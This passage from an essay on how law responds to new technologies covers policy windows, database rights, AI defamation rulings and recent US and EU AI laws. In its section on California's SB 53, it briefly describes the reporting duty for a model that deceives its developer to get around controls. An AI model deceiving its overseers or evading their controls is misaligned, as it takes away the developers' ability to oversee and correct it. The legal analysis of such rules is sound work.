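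There are exceptions. The European Commission proposed the GDPR 17 months before Snowden's disclosures, and the EU adopted it almost three years after them. The political scientist Priscilla Regan, whose work the National Research Council cites, found that major American privacy bills spent years or even decades in Congress before they passed. She thought members expected little electoral reward for supporting them.

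The council also describes a scheme by another political scientist, James Q. Wilson, that may explain the delay. A privacy law usually benefits a great many people slightly but burdens a few agencies or companies enough that they resist it. A scandal gets the larger group's attention for a while. The London booksellers needed 15 years to get a law that would benefit them directly at readers' expense, although the same reasoning suggests that an industry in that position should succeed quickly.

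### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon offered a general account of such timing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise it as three separate streams: problems that could get officials' attention, solutions that experts and campaigners have worked out, and political conditions. A "policy window" is a brief opportunity to join the streams. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs do this by spending time and money to link a solution they favour to a problem that officials care about at that moment.

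On this account, a solution often has to exist before the problem becomes urgent, because attention fades before anyone can draft a law. This fits the two-operator bill and also the booksellers' long wait after 1695, when they had no solution the Commons would accept.

A window may open because of what Kingdon called a focusing event, which can be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or "the personal experience of a policy maker" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). For example, California's legislators were among the people whose records the payroll intruder had reached. In the 1970s, according to the National Research Council, a few dissatisfied recent graduates in senior congressional staff jobs took the chance to restrict access to student records.

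Laws prompted by a single event tend to cover little beyond what that event exposed. For example, the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, passed after a newspaper published Robert Bork's video rental history, gave video rental records better protection than many kinds of medical information had.

The political scientist Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined a focusing event more narrowly than Kingdon did. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or show that harm is possible, and the harm must be concentrated in one place or group. The public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. The sinking of the *Titanic* meets every condition. Secret wiretapping does not meet the last one, and a court ruling is not really this type of event, although some rival theories count important rulings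 as shocks.

Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will have much effect. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters do not change what governments work on, and that school shootings attract great attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because each side in a bitter dispute keeps promoting its own account of the problem.

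They also cite evidence that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change. More often, experience builds up over several events, or a government learns from its neighbours. Both happened with information technology. Congress had already seen the *Republic* and *Prinz Joachim* incidents when it responded to the *Titanic*, and other states followed California's example on breach notices after the ChoicePoint affair.

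A broader test starts with disasters and then checks what governments did. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for 85 countries. Each government had rated its own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 to 5. The study compared the change in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with each country's disasters in the first period, relative to its long-term average.

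The frequency and severity of a country's disasters were only very weakly related to how much it improved, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. Sixty-three of the countries reported progress, but countries with similar disasters could report very different amounts. Chile and Japan, for example, both had an unusually bad period, but Chile reported far more change.

The direction of a response can also be hard to predict. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found no significant rise in American state laws tightening gun restrictions after mass shootings. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Congress could likewise have answered the Prodigy ruling with a much narrower immunity.

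These two studies are better evidence about triggers than the table is, because they include events that were not followed by a new law. However, floods and shootings differ from piano rolls and search engines, and governments may rate themselves too favorably.

Kingdon's model is harder to test. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they acknowledge complaints that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* adds that most of these studies engage only superficially with wider theories of policy. With definitions this loose, almost any law will appear to have passed through a policy window, so the radio watch's fit with the model is weak evidence for it.

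### Have the lags become shorter?

Lags seem to have shortened over time, but the trend mostly disappears without printing. Printing, the oldest technology in the table, has the longest lag, and several of the shortest belong to the internet. Congress required a radio watch in 1912 after a lag of 12 years, shorter than the lag for delisting a century later, and England's 116-year lag ended only in 2004.

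Recent technologies also have not existed long enough to produce long lags. Google began in 1998, so no right that followed it can have a lag of more than 28 years by 2026. Someone compiling the Kodak lags in 1950 would have found 15 years for New York, 17 for Georgia and 19 for Germany, but no figure for England, where judges had not yet acted. They might have concluded that the law needed less than two decades to deal with a new camera.

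Lags may have shortened because judges have more general laws to extend. The Court of Justice could apply the Directive and the Charter to Google without waiting for legislators. But Georgia's judges did something similar in 1905 using natural law and a few old precedents.

Fifteen cases would be too few to settle the question even if they were independent, and some are not. Georgia's judges were responding to New York's, and both courts had read the same article by Warren and Brandeis. The cases are also famous, most of them because the law changed.

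Such a list rarely includes claims that failed or have yet to be recognized. Americans still have no general right to have search results delisted, and Congress has never passed a general breach-notice law. Kenneth Zeran argued for a duty to remove known libels, but American law does not impose one. Leaving these claims out makes recognition look quicker and more certain than it was. A fair estimate would need a list of complaints about new technologies compiled by someone who didn't know which of them would lead to a law.

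## Did the technology itself cause the new law?

Measuring a recognition lag assumes that technology changes first and law follows. The usual version of this idea is the pacing problem, the claim that law cannot keep up with technological change. A 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert has "The Pacing Problem" as its subtitle. Jones regards the pacing problem as a form of technological determinism, the belief that machines develop independently and then reshape society.

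American legislators understood telephones long before 1967, but they were reluctant to restrain the police. That is a different problem from being slow, so the 89-year lag over telephone taps supports the claim less than it seems to.

Legal rules have also come before a technology was widely used. Venice gave its first printing monopoly to the man who brought the press to the city, and France restricted automated decisions in 1978, when few people had encountered one.

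### What goes wrong when technology changes

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) argues that new technology can create legal problems because it lets people do new things, which existing rules may not fit. American lawyers had two treatises on railway law by 1858, and a century later they were asking whether data in a computer counted as "writing" under the law of wills. An electric can opener, by contrast, saves time but needs no new law. Bennett Moses still objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because that treats them as two things that each have a measurable stage of progress.

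Bennett Moses distinguishes four problems, and the history of information technology has examples of them all.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Conduct may need new rules of its own | No ship had to keep a radio operator awake |
| Nobody is sure how existing rules apply | Prodigy could have been a publisher or a distributor |
| Existing rules cover too much or too little | After *Olmstead*, the Fourth Amendment did not cover most telephone taps |
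| A rule rests on an assumption that is no longer true | Sweden's open records were harmless while people had to look things up on paper |

These problems need different solutions. An appeal court can settle a legal uncertainty with one ruling, without giving anyone a new right, but it could hardly have drawn up a work schedule for ships' radio operators.

But people can disagree about which problem they have. Composers thought copyright law covered too little because it left out piano rolls. The manufacturers could reply that Congress had meant to protect only readable scores. The rolls were the same on either view, so the two sides disagreed about the purpose of copyright.

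Bennett Moses also doubts that careful drafting can prevent these problems. A "technology-neutral" statute avoids naming particular devices, but its drafters can test it only against the devices they know. The EU's rule on decisions made "solely" by automated means names no device, yet it fitted SCHUFA's credit scores badly. Bennett Moses would rely more on courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules.

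### The same device in different countries

Jones mainly argues against technological exceptionalism, the theory that some technologies differ enough to require systematic changes in the law. The legal scholar Ryan Calo has defended a version of it, arguing that the internet and robots have "essential qualities" that drive legal debate. Jack Balkin replied, in a passage quoted by Kaminski (2023), that people keep finding new uses for a technology, so it may be unhelpful to call its features at one moment essential.

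Jones tests the theory by comparing countries. Her argument runs as follows.

1. If a technology's features drive legal change, the same technology should lead to the same pattern of legal change wherever people adopt it.
2. Printing, cameras, computers, the internet and drones all spread to several countries.
3. Those countries made different laws, or none, at different times.
4. The features of the technology therefore did not drive the law.

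Much of her evidence comes from privacy law, but drones are a more recent example. Three American states imposed moratoriums on them, and the federal aviation regulator banned commercial flights until it had written rules. Britain added drones to its existing code of practice for surveillance cameras, and Germany applied its 1907 rule on publishing people's pictures.

Her closest comparison is between the American and Canadian decisions on the OncoMouse, a mouse that scientists engineered to be prone to cancer. It became the first animal patented in the United States. Canada refused to patent it, and the Canadian Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2002, although the two countries' patent statutes used almost identical words. Neither the mouse nor the wording of the statutes can explain the difference. The Canadians considered a genetically engineered mammal much more novel than the Americans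 did.

The comparison shows only that a technology's features are not enough to produce a particular law, but they could still be one of its causes. A dropped match helps cause a fire in a dry forest, although it would not start one in a wet forest. Cameras could likewise have contributed to New York's 1903 statute even though England had cameras and no such statute.

The result also depends on how closely one compares the laws. The five early data protection laws, for example, came within eight years of one another. Someone arguing that computers drove the law can cite this timing, while Jones can cite the differences in whom the laws bound. The countries are also not independent tests, because legislators and judges borrow from abroad. Similar laws may result from copying, and a court may choose a different rule because it has seen another country's rule work badly.

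Jones argues that "technology" should cover the organisations, skills and political power around a machine as well as the machine itself. On that definition, France and the United States did not have the same technology in 1974, because different organisations were using computers for different purposes. Her comparison of the two countries therefore does not hold technology constant. It works only with the narrower definition she rejects, which treats a computer as the same technology everywhere. She can fairly answer that she adopted that definition to refute people who believe it.

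Jones accepts that starting with a technology and looking for its legal effects is a legitimate method. She says it can detect causes that her preferred approach, studying how lawyers interpret technologies, is not suited to finding. Her evidence is strong against the view that a device determines what law follows, but much weaker against the more modest view that a device creates an opportunity or a problem, which people then handle in their own way. Without radio there could be no duty to listen for distress calls, but radio did not determine how many operators a ship needed or what the captain should pay for neglecting the watch.

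### Which uncertainty has arisen?

If a technology's features settle so little, there is not much point in arguing about whether it is exceptional. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, suggest that lawyers should instead identify the kind of legal uncertainty they face:

- **Application:** does existing law cover this conduct, and how? The Supreme Court had to decide whether a piano roll was a copy.
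- **Normative:** does the law still achieve its aims? After *Olmstead* the rule on wiretaps was clear, but Brandeis thought it defeated the purpose of the Fourth Amendment.
- **Institutional:** who has the authority and competence to decide? Tsige argued that any new privacy right should come from legislatures.

The question of whether courts or legislatures should make new law deserves its own category, because judges decided so many of these cases on that basis. Chief Judge Parker in *Roberson*, Justice Day in *White-Smith* and Sir Robert Megarry in *Malone* each saw some merit in the complaint before him but left it to the legislature.

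Crootof and Ard then ask lawmakers to choose deliberately between a permissive approach, which lets people use a technology until someone shows a need for rules, and a precautionary one, which restricts it at the start. The choice affects who has to campaign for change, because the people harmed must organise against a permissive rule, while those who expect to profit must organise against a precautionary one. Those who expect to profit are often fewer, richer and better connected.

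Sweden relaxed its permit rule for computerised records after nine years, while section 230 has lasted for thirty. This suggests that legislatures will correct a rule that is too strict sooner than one that is too lax, but two cases are weak evidence, and many people do not regard section 230 as a mistake.

Liu, Maas and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, also oppose making law one technology at a time. They note that Virginia, California and China all acted in 2019 against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI), with Virginia targeting pornography made without consent. Lawmakers who focus on fake video may overlook fake text, as well as crude edits that need no AI but can deceive people just as well. Liu and colleagues want a general model of how technology disrupts legal systems. Crootof and Ard see no need to single out disruptive technologies, since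 any technology can raise all three kinds of uncertainty.

Their approach is easier to use, but it is a method for lawyers and is not meant to explain history. Two countries can face the same uncertainty and resolve it differently, as happened in the OncoMouse cases.

### Panic and the common law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) attributes new laws mainly to fear. In this account, people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws that suit established interests and soon go out of date. The Catholic Church called printing a "divine art" before it drew up an index of prohibited books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and the U.S. Senate held hearings.

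Elevators are Dickinson's example from outside the media. A New York department store installed the first passenger elevator in 1857 and later removed it because customers would not use it. As elevators spread, judges mostly applied the ordinary rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others, but legislatures still added detailed statutes. Minnesota required licensed elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning.

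Dickinson would rely mostly on the common law, whose general rules do not depend on any particular machine. He argues that a developer could be liable for a chatbot's false statements if it designed the chatbot carelessly or left a falsehood in place after learning of it, because libel law has never required that a person compose the offending words. He cites a 1983 Georgia case over a telephone book that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

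Statutes can go out of date. Congress wrote the two-cent price for recorded music into the 1909 Copyright Act and did not raise it until 1976.

Dickinson's account of panic is less convincing. Comic book publishers censored themselves because they feared regulation, and he mentions no statute when discussing novels and magazines. Some fears were also reasonable. He acknowledges that early lifts were notoriously unreliable, and a passenger could not inspect the rope.

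The larger problem is that common-law courts often gave injured people no remedy. Two examples are elevator cases that Dickinson cites as evidence of public anxiety. In 1880 a New York court rejected a claim by a man who had fallen down an elevator shaft, because there was no evidence of how the door came to be open. In 1895 Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. Roberson, Olmstead and Malone also lost under the general law of their time.

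Dickinson could reply that these refusals were not necessarily failures. He argues that someone who suffers a loss has not always been wronged, and that private insurance is often a better way to deal with accidents. That may be true of some falls down elevator shafts, but Roberson could hardly have insured herself against her face appearing in a flour advertisement, and the *Titanic*'s passengers needed someone to be listening for distress calls before there was any loss to sue over.

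The common law has also done what Dickinson hopes for, in Georgia in 1905 and Ontario in 2012. He accepts that new technology sometimes needs legal innovation. When nobody can trace an AI accident to a particular fault, he says, courts could leave the loss with the victim, make the company prove that it was careful, or impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). He does not choose among these options, which would have very different consequences for the victim, so judges relying on existing law would still have to choose.

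### A right that Europe created and America did not

Databases of facts allow a closer comparison than most cases, because Europe and the United States had similar technology, considered the same right and made opposite decisions.

In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a case about a publisher that had copied listings from a small Kansas telephone company's directory without permission. The Court held that names and numbers are facts, which copyright does not protect, and that listing them alphabetically is not original. It rejected the view of some lower courts that a compiler's hard work, or "sweat of the brow", was enough for protection.

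European countries disagreed on the same point. Britain and Ireland protected labour, while much of the continent required some intellectual creation. Britain had an estimated half of Europe's market for online databases in 1992, according to *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive*. The European Commission thought stronger legal protection gave producers an advantage, and wanted Europe to catch up with the United States. But Britain also had the English language and large information companies such as Reuters, which may explain much of its lead.

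The Commission's first proposal was fairly modest. *Exploring European Union Copyright Policy Through the Lens of the Database Directive* (2008) describes how member states turned it into a full property right during negotiations in 1994 and 1995, although Germany and France had questioned whether Europe needed the right. People who used databases had little representation. The article concludes that the Directive owed more to protectionism than to a sound understanding of the industry.

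The Database Directive of March 1996 gave the new right to anyone in the EU who had invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. The owner could stop other people from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents for 15 years, and a substantial new investment started another term. The database did not have to be original. Telephone directories, music charts and football listings could all qualify, according to Agence Europe's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2005). The US Congress considered similar bills from 1996 onwards, and the House of Representatives passed one in 1998, but none became law.

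The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the right in 2004. British horse racing's governing body had tried to use it against the bookmaker William Hill, which was publishing lists of runners. The judges held that spending money on drawing up those lists did not qualify the governing body for the right, because it had created the data rather than collected it. The ruling excluded many databases that companies produce as a by-product of their main business.

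A year later the Commission evaluated the right and found that it had "no proven impact" on the production of databases. Europe produced about one database for every two American ones in 1996, but only one for every three in 2004, according to EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*. The Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) reached the same conclusion about production. It shows that new entries in a leading trade directory began to fall in 2001, just after most member states had put the Directive into effect. New entries rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, just after the right became narrower. The rise was probably due to publishers moving existing databases online.

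These figures are rough because owners do not have to register their databases, so nobody has a complete count. The United States was ahead before 1996 and had a larger market in a single language, so its growing lead does not show that the European right did harm. Of the database owners who answered a public consultation, 50.8 per cent said that the right encouraged investment, but they had an interest in keeping it. The lack of proof does not mean that the right had no benefit, but it was supposed to increase production, and two official evaluations in 22 years could not show that it had.

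This is probably because database owners had other ways to protect themselves. According to Communia's *Database Directive Study* (2018), the study behind the 2018 evaluation called the right effective but noted that owners often used it alongside contracts, copyright and technical barriers. American companies could use contracts and passwords too, which may be why they managed without the right.

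The EU kept the database right anyway. Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law* reported that the 2005 evaluation's options included amending the right or leaving it alone. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) judged the right's costs and benefits moderate, noted that many of the people affected valued it, and found that reform would be largely disproportionate. Once the right existed, the burden of proof had in effect shifted from its supporters to the critics who wanted to change it. In 2023 the EU did exclude data generated by connected devices, such as cars, from the right.

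This history supports Jones on the main point. Computers made it cheap to copy large collections of facts in both Europe and America, but only Europe created a property right. The gap in American protection came from a ruling about a printed telephone book.

The comparison also shows a weakness in dating rights by their enactment, which marks when people gained a legal claim but not whether the claim changed what anyone did. The database right has a clear date of first binding recognition, 1996, so it would look like a success in any table of recognition lags, regardless of its effect.

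### The case against announcing rights for AI

Legislators and scholars have proposed many rights in response to AI. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) lists rights to an explanation, to human oversight, to contest automated decisions, to freedom from manipulation and to opt out of AI systems, among others. Mei and Sag think the EU uses rights as tools to manage risks and keep a union of many states stable. Many scholars instead see the EU's data and AI laws as an expression of such rights, a description Mei and Sag consider mostly rhetoric.

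They object that the language of rights gives European rules unearned authority, because a country that declines to copy the rules seems to be disregarding fundamental rights. They want supporters to provide evidence that the rules work, but they do not claim that the American approach is better.

That is a reasonable demand, and the database right shows why. But a legislature's motives do not determine whether a person has a legal right. The better test is who owes what to whom, and whether anyone can enforce the duty. The Austrian phone customer was entitled to an explanation of the credit check whether the EU had passed the rule out of respect for human dignity or to keep its market stable.

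Dickinson objects on more practical grounds that legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and that their rules may favour companies large enough to comply. In 2025 the small social network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi because a state law required it to verify users' ages. A right to have a human review every automated decision could similarly cost a new lender more, relative to its size, than an established bank.

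The French law of 1978 is the best evidence against always waiting to legislate. Someone evaluating its rule on automated decisions in 1990 would probably have found no proven benefit, but regulators and courts later used the EU's version against credit bureaus and Uber. The rule stayed useful partly because it described a kind of decision rather than a machine. Even so, many rights announced early may never be used.

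## Which AI-created responsibilities already have an owner?

How much new law AI needs depends on how much of the old law still works. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a researcher at an Arizona law school, tried to measure this for the United States. He searched four academic databases, found 5,240 candidate articles and kept 241, the latest from February 2018. They described fifty "regulatory gaps", where AI had outgrown a rule or soon would. Gutierrez sorted the gaps using an adapted version of Bennett Moses's four problems, and summarised the results in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*

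- **Novelty (12 per cent, or 6 gaps):** regulators can hardly run a standard clinical trial on a diagnostic algorithm that changes every day.
- **Obsolescence (20 per cent, or 10 gaps):** California's insurance discount for safe drivers serves no purpose if the car does the driving.
- **Targeting (26 per cent, or 13 gaps):** Colorado's drunk-driving law may cover a drunk person whose fully autonomous car is taking them home.
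- **Uncertainty (42 per cent, or 21 gaps):** people disagree about which weapons count as autonomous.

Gutierrez concluded that legislators could deal with most of the gaps by adapting existing rules. But he counted trivial and serious gaps equally, and included only those that scholars had written about. The literature he used also ends almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it predates today's chatbots and AI agents.

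A responsibility can have no owner even when there is no gap in the law. If nobody knows how an old rule applies, an injured person may have as much trouble finding someone to sue as if no rule existed.

### False statements about people

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl, who sat on its board, knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial.

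The judge gave three independent reasons for ruling against Walters, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. First, Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters admitted he had lost nothing. On the question of fault, Walters had argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was careless, but the judge replied that this would amount to strict liability for every mistake.

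*Walters v OpenAI* is a poor guide to more difficult cases because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that the court's reasoning about warnings will be harder to defend as people come to trust chatbots.

A German court reached the opposite result a year later. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from search results. It began with "Yes", described subscription traps and other dubious practices, and advised readers what to do. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. When the publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February, Google told them to use an online form, which they did. A similar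 summary still appeared on 10 February.

On 28 May the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. German judges treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to what other people publish, so it has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly responsible for the overview, because its AI had written new text with claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source listed did not mention the publishers.

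Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that the chance to check a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. They also rejected the usual reason for treating search engines leniently, that nobody could use the internet without them, because people can manage without AI summaries.

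Their most important argument about ownership was that a person harmed by a less obvious violation would have no adequate remedy against anybody if Google had to act only on obvious ones. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over the false claims, because those websites had not made them.

The two courts answered different legal questions, which explains much of the contrast. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted an order to stop, which German law allows without fault. The Munich ruling therefore does not show that Google would have to compensate everyone its AI misdescribes. The judges also thought that a duty to check a summary might arise only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained.

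On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to Google's AI Mode, which gives longer answers. Pfitzer (2026) recounts in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the AI had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor alerted Google the day he found out, but it declined to act. The judges remarked that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put his objections to its own AI.

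German courts do not all agree. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a Berlin court on 1 June rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users see them as summaries of other people's websites. That description fits an accurate summary but not the Munich overview, which contained accusations that no website had made.

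*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists earlier rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also accept some liability for AI statements. The Hamm case, which concerns unfair competition, can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Until that court rules, people in Germany have an enforceable claim, but other judges could still narrow it.

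American law is less settled. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He lists 22 false statements, all made after he had written to Google's legal department. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing the evidence, while Starbuck only had to show that he might be able to prove his case. For this motion, Google accepted that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on section 230 in any of its three arguments.

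Starbuck's evidence may not hold up. Part of it is chatbot output stating that the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and the chatbot could have invented that number as it invented crimes. Other suits have ended without a ruling. Starbuck dropped an earlier case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In August, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac ended his Ontario suit over a Google summary that had wrongly called him a sex offender, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

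### What a company's chatbot tells its customers

It is clearer who is responsible when a company's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about the company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, they could not, and the airline refused to pay.

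In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt, a customer, about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part against another. The tribunal applied the existing tort of negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable for careless statements that its customers reasonably rely on.

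In *AI and Liability*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) sees *Moffatt* as a potential precedent for a duty of care over company chatbots. But the tribunal mostly hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other judges. Courts elsewhere should still find its reasoning easy to adopt, because the airline chose the chatbot, profited from it and could correct it.

Schneier would apply the same principle to AI search summaries. He calculates that if about a tenth of them contain errors, Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The figure is probably too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but human staff could not check even a small fraction of that number.

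### Faked images and voices

Laws against deepfakes mostly grew out of laws about real pictures. New Jersey made it a crime in 2004 to distribute someone's intimate images without consent, and many other states followed. Virginia passed such a law in 2014 and extended it to faked images in 2019, less than two years after face-swapped pornography began to spread online.

Congress took longer to act. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including realistic fakes, without that person's consent. It also required platforms that host users' material to set up a removal procedure within a year. After the person depicted sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

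This duty passes all three parts of the ownership test, since the platform owes it, a request triggers it and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce it. However, the person in the picture cannot sue under the Act if the platform does nothing. The procedure resembles the copyright one that Stephanie Lenz used, but it has no counter-notice. If a platform removes a lawful picture after a mistaken request, the user who posted it has no right under the Act to get it back.

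The Act does not cover a faked voice in a song or an advertisement. In March 2024 Tennessee, the centre of the country music industry, amended a 1984 statute on people's names and likenesses to protect a person's voice, including imitations of it. Under the amended law, known as the ELVIS Act, the person can sue whoever uses the voice without permission, and in some cases whoever supplies a tool designed mainly to produce such imitations. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf, much as Haelan could enforce its rights in baseball players' photographs.

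In 2025, the Danish government proposed a broader right that would let anyone object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with an exception for satire. The plan would put this right in copyright law, although Warren and Brandeis had wanted such a right to be separate from property law.

### Labelling what AI produces

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 divides responsibility for disclosure between the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a human has reviewed it and someone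 takes editorial responsibility. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or three per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule. Companies had complained that technical standards were not ready, which shows the difficulty of assigning a task before anyone has agreed how to do it.

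Grünecker argues that the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling supports the Berlin view of search summaries, because the code does not treat providers as having written everything their models produce. This inference seems weak, because a labelling rule does not determine who is responsible for a false statement. A correctly labelled summary could still falsely accuse a publisher of fraud. The Munich judges also noted that the AI Act leaves people's existing legal remedies in place.

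### Reporting serious incidents

California and New York have made some AI developers responsible for reporting safety incidents, a duty that few people would have recognised before 2022. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

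The law defines these incidents fairly narrowly. They include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

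The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The reporting duty also applies to smaller developers. The law therefore specifies when a small company with a very powerful model must report, but sets no clear penalty if it fails to.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so as of late 2026 New York cannot yet enforce this duty.

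Both laws resemble California's breach-notice law of 2002, but under SB 53 incident reports go to officials, not to the people affected, and are exempt from public-records requests. Secrecy may encourage developers to report, and it keeps dangerous details from spreading. But it also gives outsiders little chance of noticing when a developer fails to report, although SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers.

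### Companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company and supported a California bill, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law covers chatbots designed for something like a social relationship and excludes ordinary customer-service bots.

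An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing material about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

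Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets an injured person sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. A right to sue makes sense under Shavell's criteria, since families can often find the conversations on a phone and know which company to blame. The claimant still has to show that the violation caused the injury, which may be very difficult after a suicide. A company that followed its procedure could also argue that it did what the law required, even if the procedure failed.

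### Lags since ChatGPT

Legislators passed these laws quickly if the count starts with ChatGPT's release.

| Law | Enacted | Months after ChatGPT's release | Older rule it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee voice law | March 2024 | 16 | State law on names and likenesses, 1984 |
| EU labelling rules | June 2024 | 18 | Largely new |
| Take It Down Act | May 2025 | 30 | State laws on intimate images, and copyright removal notices |
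| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 34 | Accident reports and breach notices |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | 34 | State law on undisclosed bots, 2018 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 37 | Final version largely follows SB 53 |

Several of these laws address technologies older than ChatGPT, so their delays should be counted from earlier dates. Congress took more than seven years to legislate after the first widely shared deepfakes appeared in late 2017. SB 243 came about eight years after the companion app Replika, which also dates from 2017, and New York had already passed rules for companion chatbots in May 2025. The European Commission proposed the EU law's labels for chatbots and deepfakes in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators later added the duty to mark AI output in a machine-readable form.

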